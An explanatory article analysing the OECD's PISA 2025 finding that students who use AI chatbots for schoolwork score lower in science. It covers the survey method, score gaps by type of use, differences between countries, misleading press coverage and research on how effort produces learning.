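# The OECD's finding that students who use AI chatbots for schoolwork score lower

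## What PISA measures and what it asked students about chatbots

On 8 September 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that 15-year-olds who use AI chatbots for schoolwork tasks such as drafting text score lower in science than those who say they do not. The scores and the answers about chatbots come from students who took the OECD's PISA test in 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Since 2000 it has run PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which combines a test in science, reading and mathematics with a questionnaire about students' homes, schools and attitudes. A new round normally takes place every three years and concentrates on one of the three subjects. The 2025 round concentrated on science, and the OECD compared students' science scores with their chatbot use. According to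 the OECD's foreword to the results, more than 760,000 students took part, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies (places such as Hong Kong that take part under their own name). Most of the chatbot results are OECD averages, which give each member country equal weight, regardless of population.

### The sample and the test

PISA tests a sample of students, and Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, compared it at the launch to an opinion poll. Organisers in each country sample schools, then sample students within each chosen school. England's national report, the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education's *PISA 2025* (2026), describes a plan to test 40 pupils in each of 200 schools, with two similar schools in reserve for each school in case it declined. In the end, 5,619 pupils in 183 schools took part. Statisticians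 then weight the results so that a group with too few pupils in the sample still counts for its proper share.

The test lasts two hours and covers two subjects per student. In all but six of the participating systems, students work on a computer, which selects later blocks of questions based on how the student did on earlier ones. The science questions require students to explain natural and technological phenomena, design and judge scientific enquiries, and interpret data. The 2025 round added finding scientific information and judging whether it is credible.

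Students do not revise for the PISA test and it does not affect their grades, writes Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education and skills, in *PISA 2025*. They therefore lack the usual reasons to cram or cheat, but they also have less reason to try. In most countries, students reported putting less effort into the 2025 test than students did in 2022 and 2018, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. A PISA score therefore reflects both what students can do and how hard they tried.

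It is unclear whether students could use a chatbot during the test. The OECD's country notes give the length of the session, the types of question and the time for the questionnaire, but no rule on chatbots, and neither does the English account of the test. This omission is less important because the chatbot questions are about schoolwork, so the finding relates students' habits over the school year to their scores from a single sitting. If some students did get help from a chatbot during the test, they were probably habitual users, and the help would have raised their scores, making the reported gap smaller than the true one.

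### What a score point is worth

PISA converts students' answers into points on a scale that is comparable across rounds. The OECD average in science was 482 points in 2025. Averages ranged from 317 in Rwanda to 597 in the four Chinese regions that took part (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang).

Score differences between students in the same country are large compared with most differences between countries. On average across the OECD, a student at the 90th percentile, who outscores 90% of students, scores 258 points higher than one at the 10th. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 100 points. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and researchers use it to compare effects across different tests. It ranges from 63 points in Cambodia to more than 105 in Luxembourg and Israel, but as a rough guide, 20 PISA points are about a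 fifth of a standard deviation.

The OECD also treats 20 points as roughly what a student of about 15 learns in a year. The estimate uses a method that Avvisati and Givord developed in 2021 and 2023, which the OECD has now applied to ten countries and economies, including some that changed their testing dates between 2015 and 2025. The average was again about 20 points in all three subjects, after controls for gender, family background and immigrant status.

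Yearly gains vary widely around the average. In science, the gain is 28.1 points in Scotland, 24.5 in England, 13.8 in the United States and 13.7 in Serbia. The individual estimates are also imprecise. The American one has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a true value anywhere from about 5 to 22 would fit the data. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reported a 28-point gap between students who never draft with a chatbot and those who do so daily. That gap equals 1.4 years of learning by the 20-point rule, about one year at the Scottish pace and about two at the Serbian pace.

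The OECD offers the rule as a benchmark for changes in scores over time, and warns against using one estimate to convert any difference into years of schooling. The pace of learning at 15 is a poor guide to the pace at 12 or 17, so large gaps convert especially badly. Cormann, who leads the OECD, nevertheless used the launch speech to convert an 85-point gap between students from richer and poorer families into "about four years of learning". For chatbots, the conversion gives only a sense of scale, and does not mean that a chatbot user has lost a year of school.

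### Family background and "adjusted" scores

That 85-point gap separates the quarter of students highest on the OECD's index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS) from the quarter lowest on it. The OECD builds the index from students' questionnaire answers about their parents' education, their parents' occupations and the possessions in their home. Because of the gap, any habit that is more common in well-off homes will tend to go with high test scores, whether or not it helps students learn. The OECD therefore rarely compares groups of students without making some allowance for family background.

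To deal with this, the OECD publishes adjusted scores alongside the plain ones. They come from a regression, a procedure that finds the equation which best fits the data. In simplified form the equation is:

score = *a* + *b* × ESCS + *c*

Here *a* is a starting level, *b* is the number of points associated with one step up the socio-economic index, and *c* is a separate amount for each answer about chatbot use, such as "never" or "every day". Once the computer has found the best values, the OECD can calculate adjusted scores, which predict what each group of users would score if all the groups had the same family background.

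Adjusting for background can widen a score gap or narrow it. As a hypothetical example, suppose each step on the index goes with 30 extra points, and daily users are half a step above non-users. Based on background alone, daily users should score 15 points higher. If they actually score 10 points lower, the gap is 10 points before adjustment and 25 points after.

The adjustment is also limited, because socio-economic status accounts for only 12% of the variation in science scores within countries, on average across the OECD. *Student school life and beyond*, the chapter of the results that covers chatbots, adjusts the scores by frequency of use for the student's own background. Elsewhere it often adjusts for the average background of the school as well. The OECD also ran a separate regression for each type of chatbot use, so the adjusted score for students who draft with a chatbot every day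 does not account for whether they also use one every day to summarise their reading, as many presumably do. Nor do the regressions include how well students were doing before they took up chatbots, because PISA tests each student only once.

### The four questions about chatbots

Students said how often they use AI chatbots, with ChatGPT as the example, for four purposes in their schoolwork:

- to summarise a text they had to read
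- to conduct preliminary research on a new topic
- to draft text for writing assignments
- "to help me learn"

For each purpose, students chose one of five answers, from "never or almost never" up to "every day or almost every day". The three answers in between were roughly once or twice a year, a month or a week.

In this account, "task-specific use" means summarising, preliminary research and drafting, and "general use" means using chatbots "to help me learn". The OECD describes this last category as a label for a variety of other purposes, and it was the most common of the four.

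In the OECD's comparisons, a non-user is a student who answered "never or almost never" for the purpose in question, though the same student may use a chatbot every day for something else. On average across OECD countries, only 14% of students gave that answer for all four purposes. Press reports that contrast students who use AI with students who do not are therefore mostly describing whether students use it for one particular purpose, and many of the "non-users" use chatbots for other work.

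The OECD also combines the four answers into a single index, AIUSESCH, on which a higher value means more frequent use overall. The index is useful for comparing countries but poorly suited to studying the effects of different kinds of use, because a student who drafts every essay with a chatbot can get much the same value as a student who asks one to explain a science topic every evening.

The questions omit details that a teacher would want to know. They do not distinguish general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from AI tutoring tools built to give hints and withhold answers. They measure how often students use a chatbot but not for how long, so two minutes a day and two hours a day both count as daily use. PISA did collect hours per day for digital devices in general. The questions also do not identify the school subject, which is a problem because the outcome is a science score and the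 named tasks are mostly reading and writing.

The largest omission is what students did with the output. A student who asks for a draft, compares it with their own and rewrites both would give the same answer as one who pastes the draft in unchanged, if both do this equally often. The wording "to help me learn" is even broader. It could cover a practice quiz, a worked explanation or the solution to a homework problem, and a student may sincerely regard all of them as help with learning. A separate question asked how often students had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in lessons, but it doesn't show what they did at home. All of these answers are self-reported, with the errors that self-reporting brings.

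Timing also limits the finding. Chatbots of this kind reached the public only in late 2022, and PISA tested students in 2025, so these students had between two and three years to use one. Their science scores at 15 reflect all their schooling, most of which took place before these chatbots were available.

### Where the data are weak

Six countries missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* lists them, and they are marked with an asterisk throughout the results. The standards include participation rates of at least 85% for schools and 80% for students, and a limit on exclusions. Countries without an asterisk may also have sampling problems. For example, the OECD accepted the results for the United Kingdom without Scotland in full, although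 the exclusion rate there was 7.6% against a target of 5%.

The American data have the most serious problems. School and student participation rates were both below the target, and exclusions were too high. The OECD calculates that, in the worst case, missing schools could shift the results by about 15% of a standard deviation, or around 15 points, and missing students could separately shift them by the same amount. It cannot tell whether the results are more likely to be too high or too low. More than 40% of the American students who took the test also never received the questionnaire. About half of them missed it because of decisions by individual states, which left systematic gaps in coverage. The rest missed it for reasons that probably have nothing to do with the students, such as their schools testing early, while the questionnaire was suspended nationally. The OECD's country note for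 the United States therefore reports no questionnaire results, so American schools have to rely on data from other countries when they debate chatbots.

Organisers in Albania did not contact schools with fewer than 21 eligible students. Earlier PISA rounds suggest that students at these schools differ from those at larger ones in family background and results. Weighting cannot fully correct for leaving out a whole type of school, so the OECD limits what it publishes from the Albanian questionnaires.

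These limitations probably don't matter much for the average chatbot finding. Albania is not an OECD member, and each member country is only one of 38, so even a 15-point error in one of them would move the OECD average by less than half a point. In England, the pupils who did not respond were slightly more likely to have been eligible for free school meals. The Oxford and UCL researchers therefore consider comparisons between groups of pupils within the country safer than comparisons with other countries or earlier years. The chatbot gap is a comparison between groups of pupils within countries. Results for single countries deserve more care, especially the marked ones. The OECD's reviewers assessed these limitations in February 2026, but the figures may still change, because the OECD's *Reader's Guide* allows for adjustments if new evidence about the data emerges.

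## What the OECD found about chatbot use and science scores

On average across OECD countries, students who never use a chatbot to draft text, summarise reading or do preliminary research score higher in science than students who do. Students who use one weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as those who never do. The results vary widely by country. Students who regularly use chatbots to draft text score well below other students in New Zealand but well above them in Thailand.

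### How common chatbot use is

According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. The OECD also found that about one student in five uses a chatbot almost daily. Fewer students use them at least weekly for set tasks. A Ukrainian news report, *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low*, gives OECD averages of 30% for summarising and 29% for drafting, compared with 42% and 43% in the Ukrainian regions that took part.

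On average across the OECD, 14% of students don't use chatbots at all, but The Star reported almost 40% for Japan and 4% for Viet Nam. Schleicher lists ten education systems where more than 40% of students use a chatbot for drafting at least weekly, with Viet Nam highest at 52%. In 20 other systems, most students use one for drafting no more than twice a year.

Where almost all students use chatbots, there are few non-users to compare with the users. If 4% of students were non-users, a sample the size of England's would include about 225 of them. A student who avoids chatbots when nearly all their classmates use them may also be unusual in other ways.

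### The gap for drafting

The most widely quoted result is about drafting. After adjustment for socio-economic profile, students who never or almost never draft with a chatbot average 509 points in science, while those who do so every day or almost every day average 481. For comparison, the national average is 509 in Australia and 480 in Hungary.

The 28-point gap, or 1.4 years by the 20-point rule, is about 0.28 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, the average student who drafts with a chatbot daily outscores about 39% of those who never do. In a random pair with one student from each group, the daily drafter would score higher about 42% of the time. The groups overlap so much that a student's score is a poor guide to whether they draft with a chatbot.

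The score gap associated with chatbot use is about a third of the 85-point gap in the PISA results between students from the best-off and worst-off families. It is also much smaller than the gap linked to leisure use of digital devices at school. Schleicher reports that students who spend up to an hour a day on such use score 72 points higher than those who spend five to seven hours. The chatbot gap is larger than the 11-point gap between students who report frequent digital distraction in science lessons and those who report none. All these comparisons except the 85-point one allow for socio-economic profile, though not always in the same way.

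Students who draft with a chatbot every day average 481, one point below the OECD average of 482 for all students. They trail students who never draft with a chatbot because that group scores far above the average. If daily drafters are one of the weaker groups, it seems odd that they score so close to the average. Either some less frequent users score even lower, or students who skipped the question pull the average down. The second explanation is plausible because students who leave a questionnaire unfinished are often weaker or less motivated.

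In its overview, the OECD reports a gap smaller than 28 points, with students who do not use AI for specific tasks outperforming those who do by "around 20 points", or about one year of schooling. The 28-point gap is between the two ends of the frequency scale for drafting alone, while the 20-point gap appears to be between non-users and users of every frequency, averaged over drafting, summarising and preliminary research. Including weekly and monthly users narrows the gap because they generally score higher than daily users.

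The OECD does not say in the overview whether the 20-point gap is adjusted for family background. If it is not, the gap between students from similar homes is probably wider, because students who don't use chatbots tend to come from poorer homes.

### Why the pattern is not a straight line

For both summarising and preliminary research, students who never use a chatbot tend to score highest in science. Moderate users, who use one between once a month and twice a week, score higher than students who use one only once or twice a year and those who use one daily. If each use reduced learning a little, scores would instead fall steadily as use became more frequent. The OECD found a similar pattern for drafting, but with a smaller advantage for moderate users.

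The low scores of students who use chatbots least often are the hardest to explain as harm from chatbots. A student who has a chatbot summarise two texts a year still reads almost everything else, and cannot have lost much practice. Yet these students score below non-users and below classmates who use a chatbot every week. Something other than the chatbot must account for most of that difference. They may have been weaker students to begin with, or they may have answered the questionnaire carelessly. The same explanation could apply to daily users, so we can't attribute the whole 28 points to chatbots just because these students use them heavily.

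The drop in scores from weekly to daily use fits the idea of harm better, but it also fits the idea that struggling students turn to chatbots more often.

*Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune article, suggested a "Goldilocks effect", in which a moderate amount of AI is best. The OECD makes a similar comparison with the time students spend on digital devices for learning at school, where moderate users score higher than both non-users and very heavy users. But the two patterns differ for non-users. Students who use no devices at school score relatively poorly, and the OECD suggests that some of them attend schools with too few devices. Students who never use a chatbot for a given task score well. The results for set tasks therefore support only the narrower claim that moderate users score higher than other chatbot users, and give non-users no reason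 to start.

The OECD also suggests that "moderate and intentional use" may be associated with better performance. The questionnaire does not measure intention, so the word "intentional" is the OECD's interpretation.

### Using a chatbot "to help me learn"

The results for general use of chatbots to help with learning are less negative. The OECD found that, after adjustment for socio-economic profile, weekly users and non-users have similar science scores. Students who use a chatbot almost every day score lower than non-users, as do those who use one twice a month or less.

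The Star went further, reporting in a Bloomberg story that weekly users outperform all their peers, including those who never use a chatbot. The OECD describes the groups as similar in the chapter, the overview and Schleicher's summary. Both accounts could be right if the weekly users' average is a few points higher and the OECD considers that difference too small to matter. The OECD's description is safer, because small differences between survey averages can arise by chance.

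Elsewhere in the chapter, the OECD writes that moderate users score slightly higher than students who use AI "either rarely or intensively", which may have added to the confusion. That comparison leaves out students who never use a chatbot.

"Moderate" also means different things in different parts of the results. For summarising and research, the OECD counts use once or twice a month as moderate, and students in this group do relatively well. For general use, it includes the same frequency in occasional use, and students in that group score below non-users. A school that advised students to use chatbots "in moderation" would therefore need to specify the purpose and the frequency.

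Weekly users tied with non-users, so not all regular use of a chatbot for schoolwork goes with lower scores. The tie doesn't show that general use is harmless, because weekly users might have scored higher or lower without a chatbot.

### How the results differ between countries

The average gap is around 20 points, but its size and direction vary from place to place. Schleicher reports that students who draft with a chatbot at least weekly score 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. The Canadian and New Zealand figures are less certain than most because of the sampling problems there.

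These national figures are not directly comparable with the 28-point OECD gap, which is between students who draft with a chatbot daily and those who never do. The national figures combine weekly and daily drafters. For Thailand and Macao, Schleicher compares this combined group with their "classmates", who presumably include occasional users. The groups therefore differ less in chatbot use, so a 29-point gap in Canada probably means that the gap between daily drafters and non-users there is wider than the OECD average.

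Macao ranks third in science with 541 points and Thailand ranks 53rd with 432, yet both are among the ten systems where drafting with a chatbot is most common. Perhaps chatbots spread first among stronger students there, or schools set different kinds of writing. If the figures do not account for family background, better access in well-off homes could also explain part of the advantage. Because the gap changes direction between countries, chatbot use alone is unlikely to explain it.

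The OECD reports that in most countries and economies, students who do not use chatbots for specific tasks outperform their peers. The result is weaker for its combined index of all four purposes. After adjustment for the socio-economic profile of students and schools, higher index values appear to go with lower science scores in 37 of the 91 participating systems. In the others, the link is positive, too weak to distinguish from chance, or unknown for lack of data.

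The index may produce fewer negative results because it combines drafting with general use, and weekly general users score as well as non-users. It also works best for a straight-line relationship, in which each step up in use goes with the same change in score. If scores fall, rise and fall again as use increases, a straight line can miss much of the pattern.

### Why national averages say little about individual students

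The OECD also compared countries' average chatbot use with their average science scores. Countries where students use chatbots more tend to score lower, but the relationship is loose. Schleicher gives an R² of 0.16, which means that a straight line fitted to the countries' averages accounts for 16% of the variation in national scores. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.4, where −1 would mean that every country was exactly on a downward-sloping line.

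High-scoring systems differ especially widely in their use of chatbots, so high scores are possible with either heavy or light use. Singapore (560 points) and Korea (526) have large national programmes for digital learning, and Singapore's explicitly includes AI tools. Students in Japan (538) and Estonia (527) use chatbots less, and the OECD describes those countries' digital policies as less comprehensive. Taiwan, which PISA lists as Chinese Taipei, scores 540 with relatively low chatbot use, although it has had a large digital learning programme since 2021.

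The lower scores in countries with heavier chatbot use may also reflect causes other than chatbot use. Many of these countries are poorer than the OECD average, and poorer countries tend to score lower in PISA. The OECD suggests that school systems with low scores may also have adopted AI tools faster to make up for their weaknesses. It similarly suggests that weak results may have led to phone bans, which are more common in countries that tend to score lower in science.

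Even a strong relationship between countries would not show how chatbot use relates to scores within them. Across countries, heavier use goes with lower scores, but PISA found that students in Thailand who regularly draft with a chatbot score higher than other students there. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a relationship between groups also holds for the individuals in them.

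Changes over time show a different pattern from results at a single point in time. The table lists the ten systems where Schleicher reports the highest shares of weekly drafting, in descending order.

| System | Science score, 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 457 | no comparable figure |
| United Arab Emirates | 458 | +26 |
| Mongolia | 424 | +12 |
| Singapore | 560 | −2 |
| Türkiye | 494 | +18 |
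| Saudi Arabia | 413 | +23 |
| Ukrainian regions (17 of 27) | 448 | −1 |
| Philippines | 373 | +17 |
| Thailand | 432 | +23 |
| Macao | 541 | −2 |

Of the nine systems with comparable figures, six gained at least 12 points between 2022 and 2025, and Schleicher counts all six among the systems that improved. The other three changed by two points or less. Japan, where almost 40% of students use no chatbot for schoolwork, fell by 9 points over the same period. These results make it harder to blame chatbots for the fall in scores elsewhere, though they don't show that chatbots raised anyone's score. Several of the improving systems started from a low level, and many other things changed in their schools over those years.

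### The long fall in PISA scores

The OECD published two separate results on the same day in September 2026: a gap in scores between students who use chatbots and students who do not, and a fall in average scores to the lowest levels PISA has recorded in all three subjects. Most of the fall came too early for chatbot use to explain it.

The OECD average in science trended downward from 2009 to 2022, according to the OECD's press release. Reading scores peaked around 2012 and then declined, and mathematics scores fell sharply after 2018, according to the OECD's chapter on performance. Between 2015 and 2025, the OECD average fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, but by only 7 in science.

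Chatbots have been available only since late 2022, so they could have affected only the change in scores from 2022 to 2025. The OECD measured the gap between chatbot users and other students in science, and average science scores across OECD countries were stable over that period, so there was no overall fall that chatbots could have caused.

The stable average gives a rough check on how much of the gap chatbots could have caused. If they caused all 20 points, and half of students used them for such tasks, the average science score in 2025 would be 10 points lower than it would have been without chatbots. Something else would then have had to raise scores by about 10 points in three years to keep the average level. Half is a cautious assumption, since in most participating systems at least half of students draft with a chatbot at least monthly.

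Some of that rise might have come from students recovering from COVID-19 school closures. Chatbots could therefore still have done harm, especially if the harm was smaller than 20 points or limited to the heaviest users. But the calculation is hard to reconcile with the average chatbot user having lost a year of science learning.

It is less clear whether chatbots have affected reading scores. The average fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, about half of the total fall since 2015, so the decline sped up as chatbots spread. OECD figures also show that science scores fell among better-off students after 2022, and frequent chatbot users tend to come from better-off homes. Both trends give some reason to suspect that chatbots are lowering scores, but other changes affecting these students in the same years could also explain them.

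Other evidence suggests earlier causes. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test taken mainly by children aged 9 and 10. Many children who took PIRLS in 2016 were old enough for PISA in 2022, so researchers can check whether a fall at 15 had already appeared in primary school. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores had already appeared at that stage. The second PIRLS round in the comparison took place in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

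Schleicher reports that, besides making less effort on the 2025 test, students spent more time on social networks than students did in 2022. "Hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled to 9% of cases between 2018 and 2025. Schleicher acknowledges that none of this proves what caused the decline. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found no meaningful effect of ChatGPT use on average scores.

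### How the OECD and the press described the finding

In the chapter that contains the results, the OECD calls the relationship between AI use and science performance "complex" and writes that the differences "do not necessarily imply a negative impact". They may instead reflect who uses AI and how. Schleicher similarly notes that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI, and he describes the data as "at best" a mixed bag.

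Some of the OECD's publicity is blunter. The description of its video *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) says that "higher performing students tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this can't be right for OECD countries as a whole. Even if the 14% of students who use no chatbot for schoolwork were all in the top quarter for science, 11 of every 25 students in that quarter would still use one. The non-users are surely more spread out than that, so most high performers use chatbots for something. The results do support the claim that students who don't use chatbots for a particular task score higher on average.

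The Star's headline, "School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns", has the same problem, because it treats users as one group. The article itself explains that the 28-point gap is for drafting, and reports the better results for weekly users further down. Peoples Gazette (2026), a Nigerian news site, wrongly applied the drafting scores of 509 and 481 to preliminary research as well, and the 28-point gap to summarising.

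Several outlets reported a difference between students as a change caused by AI. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) carried a summary stating that "scores fell" where "the machine wrote the essay". PISA tested each student once, so it could not measure a fall in any student's score. In Spain, Qué!'s *Los estudiantes que usan IA para estudiar sacan peores notas* (2026) said that using AI to study lowers marks and that the PISA report makes this clear. The OECD does not conclude this, and it compared PISA scores, not teachers' marks.

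Hong's article opens by saying that PISA found AI "has led to" a decline in skills and test scores, but a few paragraphs later it quotes the OECD's caveat that the results do not necessarily imply a negative impact. The article also appears to say that weekly users and non-users score about the same when the use is summarising or research. The OECD reported that result for general use, and found that non-users tend to do better when the use is summarising or research.

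In *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, listed excessive use of AI among the factors contributing to the fall in average scores, alongside shorter attention spans and the teacher shortage. The OECD results do not establish that chatbot use contributed to the fall. Himitian (2026) asked whether AI use explains the PISA results in *¿El uso de la IA explica los resultados de PISA?*, an article for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, and noted that daily users did worse.

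Some of the first reports did not attribute the general decline in scores to AI use. The Euronews headline *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026) reports the decline without mentioning AI. *Más uso de la IA y peores resultados en PISA* (Arrilucea, 2026), in the Spanish newspaper Público, describes the combination of more AI use and worse results as a coincidence that does not prove causation.

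## The view that chatbots take over the work that produces learning

Some educators see the PISA gap as a sign that chatbots harm learning. They argue that students learn by doing mental work, and that a chatbot often does this work for them. In the foreword to the OECD's results, Schleicher compares learning to sport, which only makes people fit if they play it themselves. Schleicher writes that students learn through "a productive cognitive struggle of the mind with new material", and that technology helps them when it supports this struggle but holds them back when it "short-circuits" it. In the commentary published with the results, Schleicher calls badly used AI "a shortcut that bypasses the very cognitive work education is meant to develop".

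Schleicher also thinks that AI can help students if it becomes "a scaffold, not a crutch". The German report *OECD-Bildungsdirektor kritisiert bequeme Nutzung von KI* (2026) attributes to him the stronger claim that AI use is partly to blame for Germany's weak results. The PISA data cannot support that claim because, as Schleicher warns in the commentary, they do not prove causation.

Benjamin Riley, an American writer on education and cognitive science, contrasts chatbots with earlier educational software in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026). By one account, the earlier software helped only the 5% of students who used it as intended. Students took up chatbots without urging, so Riley worries about too much use rather than too little. The article appeared in the journal Education Next with a subtitle describing teenagers as "willingly automating cognition and learning less".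 In the blog post *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley calls generative AI "a tool of cognitive automation" and estimates, based on a single study of Chinese secondary schools, that it directly harms about half of students.

David Edwards, general secretary of the teachers' federation Education International, says that excessive use leads to children "outsourcing their learning and their thinking to a bot". He wants governments to pay for more teachers and smaller classes, which a teachers' federation would want in any case. The federation also says, more modestly, that the high scores of non-users suggest students can succeed without AI. The PISA results support that claim much better than the one about outsourcing, because the PISA questionnaire did not cover what students did with a chatbot's output.

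### How effort produces learning

To write an essay or a summary, a student has to recall what they know, organize it in their own words, and find and fix the mistakes. If a chatbot supplies the finished text, the student can skip these steps. Psychologists have studied them for decades, mostly in laboratories and long before chatbots.

Recalling something from memory, known as retrieval practice, makes it easier to remember later. Roediger and Karpicke, in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled 81% of it, compared with 75% for those who had practised recall. After a week, the students who had reread it recalled 42%, compared with 56% for those who had practised recall.

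People also tend to remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. Slamecka and Graf named this the generation effect in 1978, after experiments in which participants either read pairs of related words or worked out the second word from a clue. Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 such studies in 2007 and found an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations.

A 2020 review by Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay is more relevant to school essays than research on word pairs. It combined 56 experiments in which school students wrote about science, social studies or mathematics. Writing raised learning of the subject by 0.3 standard deviations on average. This is relevant to PISA because it gives a reason why students who write less might know less science.

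Mistakes can help too, if someone corrects them. Potts and Shanks (2014) asked people to guess the meanings of unfamiliar words before seeing the answers. Even when they guessed wrong, they later remembered the right meanings better than if they had only read them. A student who starts from a chatbot's polished draft makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to learn from.

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people retain. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007), college students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Some practised one type of problem at a time, while others had the types mixed together. The mixed group solved fewer problems than the other group during practice (60% against 89%) but more a week later (63% against 20%).

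But difficulty helps only if students can overcome it. A student who stares at a blank page for an hour gets very little practice. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that algebra students who studied worked solutions later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves. A chatbot's draft could serve as a worked solution for a beginner who studies it closely. So the research gives good reason to worry about students who hand in a chatbot's text unread, but less about those who learn from it.

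### Cognitive offloading and "metacognitive laziness"

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Writing a shopping list is an everyday example, and it is usually harmless because few people want to memorise their shopping. At school, however, teachers often set a task for the thinking it requires rather than the finished product.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) tested how offloading affects memory by having people copy patterns on a screen. When looking back at the original was quick, people relied on it and copied well, but remembered less of it in a surprise test. Slower access had the opposite effect. People who had to offload as much as possible avoided almost all of the memory loss when they knew a test was coming. A student's intention to learn may therefore matter as much as the tool.

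Students also have to plan their work, notice when they do not understand something and check the result, which psychologists call metacognition. Fan and colleagues, in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), suggested that students may leave this to a chatbot as well. They compared university students who worked on an essay with ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools or no extra help. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the researchers mapped the steps in the students' writing and found that the ChatGPT group focused mostly on interacting with the chatbot.

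The ChatGPT group's essays improved more than those of students without it, but *The Cognitive Debt Problem*, an article in an education technology newsletter, notes that the groups did not differ in how much knowledge they gained. They also applied it equally well to something new. Supporters of this view often cite the study, which shows that a better essay need not mean more learning. It does not show that the chatbot reduced learning, and the researchers wrote only of "potential" metacognitive laziness.

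Students may not notice when they are learning less. In a second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had one group read a passage repeatedly while another read it once and then tried to recall it three times. The group that reread the passage was more confident of remembering it, but a week later recalled 40% of it, while the other group recalled 61%. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for knowledge. A chatbot's draft is usually easy to read. If it also gets a good mark, the student has a second reason to think they understand the topic.

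### Two students write the same report

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, measure how fast pondweed produces oxygen bubbles when a lamp is placed at different distances from it. The bubbles come faster as the lamp gets closer, but the rate levels off at the shortest distances. Ana writes the report herself, while Ben gives a chatbot the instructions and his measurements, then edits its draft.

| Part of the report | What Ana practises | What Ben practises |
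|---|---|---|
| Aim and method | Deciding which details another person would need | Checking the draft against what he did |
| Scientific explanation | Recalling how photosynthesis works and putting it in her own words | Recognising whether an explanation looks right |
| Results | Choosing a graph and describing the pattern | Comparing the draft's description with his numbers |
| Conclusion | Working out why the rate levels off | Judging a reason that the chatbot has supplied |
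| Revision | Finding gaps in her own reasoning | Finding errors in the chatbot's text and improving its style |

The levelling off is the hardest part to explain. Ana has to think of something other than light that might limit the plant, such as carbon dioxide, and may get it wrong. Ben reads a one-sentence answer. He may understand it fully but be unable to produce it in a test a month later.

Ben gets useful practice in scientific checking if he notices that his measurements contradict the draft's claim that the rate kept rising. The PISA test also covers interpreting data and judging whether information is credible, so this sort of editing could help his score. But he can hand in a good report without doing anything in his column, whereas Ana has to attempt most of the items in hers to finish her report.

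SmartBrief's *The risk of AI*, an article for educators, lists brainstorming, gathering evidence, choosing words and revising among the work that students miss when they take the shortcut. Careful editing would restore some of the revision, but not the brainstorming. In a review of research on learning with generative AI, Microsoft (2025) also warns that students who use it for creative problem-solving can become fixated on its ideas. Ben might never consider an explanation that was missing from the draft.

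### How well the PISA results fit

Several PISA results fit this view. Students who draft with a chatbot daily score lower than those who do so weekly or never. Weekly use "to help me learn" is not associated with lower scores, which makes sense if some of these students ask for quizzes or explanations and still do the work themselves. The OECD also found that students who do not use chatbots for set tasks are more likely to seek help when they need it. The others may be asking a chatbot instead of a teacher, though students who seek help may already be more engaged.

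Fortune's summary of Hong's article suggests that almost daily use can create a "negative feedback loop". A student who lets a chatbot write one essay learns less and finds the next one harder, so is more tempted to use the chatbot again. This could explain why daily users do worse than weekly ones. PISA cannot test the idea because it does not follow the same students over time.

Schleicher reports large falls in students' success at evaluating information, reflecting critically and combining evidence from several sources. These falls are consistent with the view, since a student can avoid all three tasks by asking a chatbot for a summary, but reading scores were already falling before ChatGPT's release.

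The size of the drafting gap is harder to explain. The gap is 28 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.3 that Graham and colleagues found for writing. But their figure came from experiments that added writing to students' learning of particular topics, while PISA tests science in general. To lose 28 points through drafting alone, a student would have to miss nearly the full benefit of writing across all of school science, in less than three years. Most school writing is probably for other subjects. Students could lose more if they also hand over their reading and other homework to chatbots, but drafting alone is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

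Two other results do not fit this view. Students who use a chatbot once or twice a year for a set task score below those who use one every month or every week, although the occasional users have given up far less practice. And in Thailand and Macao, students who regularly draft with a chatbot score higher than their classmates.

Supporters could reply that regular users in Thailand and Macao were stronger students to start with and would have scored even higher without chatbots. This is possible, but differences between students could then also explain the results in Canada or New Zealand that supporters cite as evidence of harm. The learning research makes harm plausible, but the PISA gap adds little support unless researchers can separate the effect of chatbots from differences in who uses them.

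### The comparison with untested vaccines

Schleicher also objects to the way chatbots entered schools. Schools often adopt new technology on a large scale before anyone has established whether it improves learning, Schleicher writes, while few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without rigorous trials. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, published an article by Schleicher headlined "Stop turning schoolchildren into crash-test dummies" on the day of the PISA results.

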